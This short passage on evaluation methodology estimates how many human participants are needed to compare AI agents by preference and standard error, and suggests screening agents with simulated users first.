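These checks require more people than developers may expect. If people prefer one agent to another by 55% to 45%, it takes about 780 human choices to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Dividing 200 people evenly among nine agents gives about 22 people per agent, and a standard error of around 0.11 for a yes-or-no question about any one agent. Testing the agents with unfamiliar simulated users first, as Suh and colleagues suggest, can reduce the number of agents that need human participants. The developer can then concentrate on the pairs that matter most for the decision, including agents that have similar scores but treat their partner very differently.
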